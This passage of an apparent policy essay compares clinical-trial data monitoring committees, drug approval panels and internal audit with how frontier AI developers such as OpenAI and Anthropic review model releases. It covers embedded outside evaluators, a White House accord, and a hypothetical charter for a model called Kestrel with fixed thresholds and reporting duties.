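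The researchers wrote an open letter to the board, the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the reply OpenAI published from its research leaders. There is too little evidence to tell who was right, but an independent review body would have been better placed to answer the complaint than the leaders of the organisation that had dismissed them.

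On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will examine safeguards and models, including some unreleased ones, but not the SAG's past decisions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

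Under Apollo's terms, a dispute inside OpenAI could also stay hidden. Apollo's team of six may publish its conclusions, even unfavourable ones, but it may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An assessor who learned in conversation that the SAG had opposed a release might therefore be unable to report it, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

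Governments have limited means of finding out more. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for policymakers, argues that the breach probably falls below the reporting thresholds in California's SB 53 and similar state laws. Even when those laws apply, they require little more than a summary.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, claiming it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs of trouble before the attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the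 lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had found.

The warnings described in OpenAI's technical report support part of Bonta's case, though they do not prove that the company's culture was to blame. If the suit goes ahead, the state can seek the minutes and recommendations of the SAG and the SSC. In August, the 15 other states told OpenAI to preserve all documents that might be relevant to the breach.

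## Which features could be copied, and at what cost?

California's lawsuit may eventually show how OpenAI's reviewers worked under the rules they had. A developer that wanted stronger rules could copy some from clinical trials, but a data monitoring committee (DMC) has an easier question to answer than AI model reviewers do.

### Where the analogy fails

A DMC monitors one trial, which has a written protocol and usually a comparison group. The DMC for the torcetrapib trial could compare deaths in the two arms. Nobody can make this comparison for an AI model, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer hadn't released it. The model also keeps changing as engineers retrain it and add safeguards.

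The tests are also open to dispute. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings where evaluators tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

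By the time a DMC first meets, an ethics board and often a regulator have allowed the trial to begin, so the committee only has to judge whether something has gone wrong. An AI review body, however, has to judge whether a product is safe enough for the public, usually before any outside authority has approved it.

Drug approval panels face a question more like that. The FDA's advisory committees are mostly outside experts, who usually meet in public to judge whether the evidence for a finished drug is good enough. The agency can reject their advice. In November 2020, ten of the eleven voting members of one panel refused to accept a key trial as the main evidence for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three panel members resigned. Anyone could see that the agency had gone against its panel's advice. But these panels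 advise a government agency, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises the company that wants to sell the product.

Internal audit is another possible model. Internal auditors are usually employees who check whether a company's controls work and report to its board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI developers need such a department because dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected, and because developers do not seem to follow best practices in risk management. He also notes that audits create friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on individual auditors' ability to recognise bad practices.

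A follow-up, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), considers what mix of employees and outsiders would protect secrets without losing independence, and how often to audit without slowing the company too much.

An approval panel is the closer model for deciding whether to release a system, and internal audit is the closer model for checking the work behind that decision. An auditor could establish that testers had discarded two test runs, but would have no special authority on whether the remaining risk was worth taking. The data monitoring committee is most useful as a source of rules that protect reviewers from the organisation they advise.

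Nobody appears to have published a plan for applying the DMC model directly to frontier developers. The nearest work concerns more general committees. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) examines boards that review the technical and social effects of an organisation's algorithms, and notes that earlier proposals for AI ethics committees were not based on observing such bodies in practice.

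*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices for a company: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. The paper compares options instead of prescribing one design. Medicine has fairly settled answers to most of these questions for data monitoring committees.

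### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to try embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring them in on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they could observe a model during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. A DMC mostly sees what its statisticians put in a report, while an embedded evaluator might notice a problem that nobody had reported.

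Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in carrying this out. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can criticise these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

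Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but concedes the parallel is imperfect. An important difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

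OpenAI's four groups of assessors, which signed agreements in November, have shorter and narrower jobs. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research has four months for its assessment and Transluce has six weeks, and that Transluce cannot tell the public what it finds about models used only inside the company. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A second Transluce assessment, intended for early 2027, would be more relevant to the SAG because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

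The assessors' contact with staff is also limited. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

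### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page of voluntary promises, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- technical and operational controls that monitor its models during training and deployment;
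- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The second and fourth layers together come close to the internal audit department that Schuett proposed. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose both. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the fair question of who audits the AI auditors, though she runs a firm that sells such audits and would probably gain from stricter standards.

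OpenAI already had a board committee of roughly this kind, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The company has presented its November agreements with assessors as support for its promises under the accord.

MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) reviewed the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 and found better red-teaming but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who read the companies' replies for the magazine, could not tell whether the companies would have taken the same steps without the commitments.

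### Choosing and paying the reviewers

Reviewers have less reason to please management if someone else appoints them. Sponsors usually choose the members of their DMCs, so an AI developer would need to go further than medicine does to fully protect its reviewers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which approves the company's external reviewers, comes closest to outside appointment.

Letting a trust or a board committee appoint the reviewers would cost a developer little money, though outsiders may be worse than managers at recognising technical skill. Management could still steer the choice by drawing up the shortlist, so the trust or committee would need the right to add names and enough expert advice to use that right.

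A limit on equity would stop reviewers from losing money when they recommend a delay. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) already sets this standard for outside evaluators, who should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. A developer that applied the limit to its own staff reviewers would have to pay them more in cash. Five reviewers at $1 million each would cost $5 million a year. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years under its agreement with Accenture, or $200 million a year, and the reviewers would cost about 2.5 percent of that annual amount.

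A company can respect such a limit and still create dependence through other business. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

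According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers have given it access to models and free use of them. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Independent funding is therefore possible, but it may be unreliable for a service that developers will need every year. It also would not stop an evaluator from hoping for a later job at the company, though a waiting period before such moves could discourage this.

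### Fixing the evidence and the rules

A separate unit that reports the results would make selective summaries less likely. METR has part of this role at Anthropic, where it can examine much of the material examined for the Risk Report. It also tried something similar at several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

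A permanent unit would be one of the more expensive features to copy because it would need engineers skilled enough to draw out a model's abilities and computing power to repeat important tests. A developer could weaken the unit by giving it access late or supplying an old checkpoint. The unit could more easily tell that something was missing if the company's systems automatically sent it a record of every evaluation run.

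A charter with thresholds fixed in advance prevents management from deciding what a score means after seeing it. It can also improve the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the problem was a survey about how staff used the models, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions. A plan reviewers approved beforehand could have set the sample size and specified which answers would count as a warning.

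Fixed rules can also become outdated. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that developers should adopt rough rules early and keep revising them, much as they improve their products, because mature research on AI risk could take decades. He suggested that critics pay less attention to a lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks.

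Karnofsky's argument is persuasive for a company's general policy, but it does not require changing the rules while a model is under review. A developer could freeze the rules for one model and revise them before testing the next. It could still evade the freeze by choosing thresholds that no model is likely to reach, so the reviewers should have to agree to them.

Scheduled meetings make it harder for management to choose a convenient moment for review. Anthropic's Risk Reports already follow a schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that the technology company G42 promises to give its governance board evaluation results for its most advanced models at least every six months. This schedule resembles a DMC's, but the board's members are company officers, including the general counsel, so the board lacks a DMC's independence.

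Regular meetings take up staff time even when little has changed. A company could also release a model the day after a meeting and leave it unreviewed for months. A good charter would therefore require a regular schedule and an extra meeting before any major release.

### Protecting a dissenting recommendation

A duty to report overrides would make it harder for management to reject advice quietly. None of the developers' published rules includes such a general duty, although some employees and directors can find out about overrides. The report could be very short, with the recommendation, the decision and management's reasons. It could go to the board committee before a release and to a regulator a few days later, without any details that would help an attacker.

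The duty may make reviewers write less frankly if they expect a regulator or a court to read their words. Managers can also easily get round it by asking reviewers for their opinion informally and pressing them to soften it. The charter could prevent some of this by requiring reviewers to record their conclusion before they discuss it with management.

If a company can freely dissolve its review body, reviewers can lose their jobs even after winning an argument. Google announced an outside AI ethics council in March 2019 and cancelled it little more than a week later, after employees protested about one of its members. The SSC is better protected because of OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general.

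A developer could give other reviewers some of this protection with fixed terms, a budget set at the start and a promise that they will stay on until the current model's review is finished. These measures would also make a poor panel hard to remove, so the charter would need a procedure for dismissing members for misconduct, preferably with the board committee's consent. Management could also leave a panel in place but stop sending it difficult cases, so the charter should list the decisions that must go to the panel.

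### Objections

Disinterested experts are scarce. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the main evaluators as a handful of small groups. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that developers have discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which could make the shortage worse.

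A review panel needs far fewer people than the team of evaluators that produces the evidence, so it would be much easier to staff. Five members for each of the six companies that signed the accord would be 30 people, and they could include biologists, statisticians and security specialists who have never worked for an AI developer.

Developers also worry about secrecy. In September, Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control." Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

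The companies have some reason to worry. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. To limit the risk, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its team inside Anthropic keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects (METR, 2026).

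DMC members see a trial's most sensitive results but publish almost none of them while the trial is running. The need for secrecy is therefore a better reason to limit what reviewers publish than to limit what they see. Some precautions to protect secrets would also damage the review. For example, the companies have discussed having their employees observe embedded evaluators at work, which would be like letting the sponsor sit in on a DMC's closed session.

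Delay is a more serious drawback, especially when a competitor is weeks away from a similar release. Reviewers can reduce it by starting during training, and staff should be able to stop a dangerous run without waiting for a panel. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Delaying publication is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is no reason to delay telling the board.

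Another objection is that outside reviewers dilute responsibility. Managers may relax because a panel has approved the model, while the panel may assume that managers will catch whatever it missed. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability. That claim is easier to believe of an advisory panel than of one with a veto, because the chief executive still has to make and defend the decision. The SAG's advisory role would be less of a weakness if people outside management could see its advice.

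### An invented launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Kestrel on 15 June. On 1 March, before anyone tests it, the developer and five outside reviewers sign a charter. The board's safety committee chose the reviewers, who receive a fixed fee, own no shares and will serve until three months after the release. They meet on the first day of each month and can call extra meetings.

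Under the charter, Kestrel counts as dangerous if it solves at least half of 100 hidden hacking tasks, averaged over ten runs. The reviewers can then recommend a public release only if at most two of 40 hired attackers get past its safeguards. A unit that answers to the board committee runs both tests and sends the reviewers the full results, and management also sees the scores.

The table compares the launch with what could happen under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A careful company could do better than what the right-hand column describes, but version 2 would not clearly require it to.

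| Date | Under the charter | What could happen under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Kestrel solves 35 tasks on average. The reviewers recommend continuing. | The SAG might not have a report on the model yet. |
| 1 May | The average is 48. The reviewers ask for two more weeks of testing with better tools. | The testers could stop at 48, just below the threshold. |
| 15 May | The average reaches 57, so the safeguards must pass their test. | The SAG could treat the threshold as only indicative and decide that Kestrel had not crossed it. |
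| 1 June | Four of 40 attackers get through. The reviewers recommend releasing Kestrel only to vetted customers. | A summary could report that the safeguards stopped 90 percent of attackers and call them sufficient. |
| 8 June | The chief executive wants a public release anyway and must send the board committee the recommendation and the reasons for rejecting it. | The chief executive could reject the SAG's advice without notifying the committee. |
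| 10 June | The committee halts the public release. | The committee might hear about the disagreement after the release or not at all. |
| 1 July | After repairs, one of 40 new attackers gets through. The same reviewers recommend a public release. | Management could have replaced some SAG members whose terms had ended. |

If the developer releases Kestrel on 6 July, it will be three weeks late. At expected sales of $50 million a week, the delay would postpone $150 million in revenue, some of which the developer may lose to a competitor. If the chief executive would have followed the reviewers' advice anyway, the delay would have cost the same without the charter.

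The reviewers could also be wrong. If the attackers' results are independent, safeguards that stop 97.5 percent of attackers would fail the June test by chance about 8 percent of the time. Safeguards that stop only 90 percent would pass about 22 percent of the time. Repeated attempts make a wrong clearance more likely, so the charter should also limit the number of retests and require the engineers to show the reviewers what they changed.
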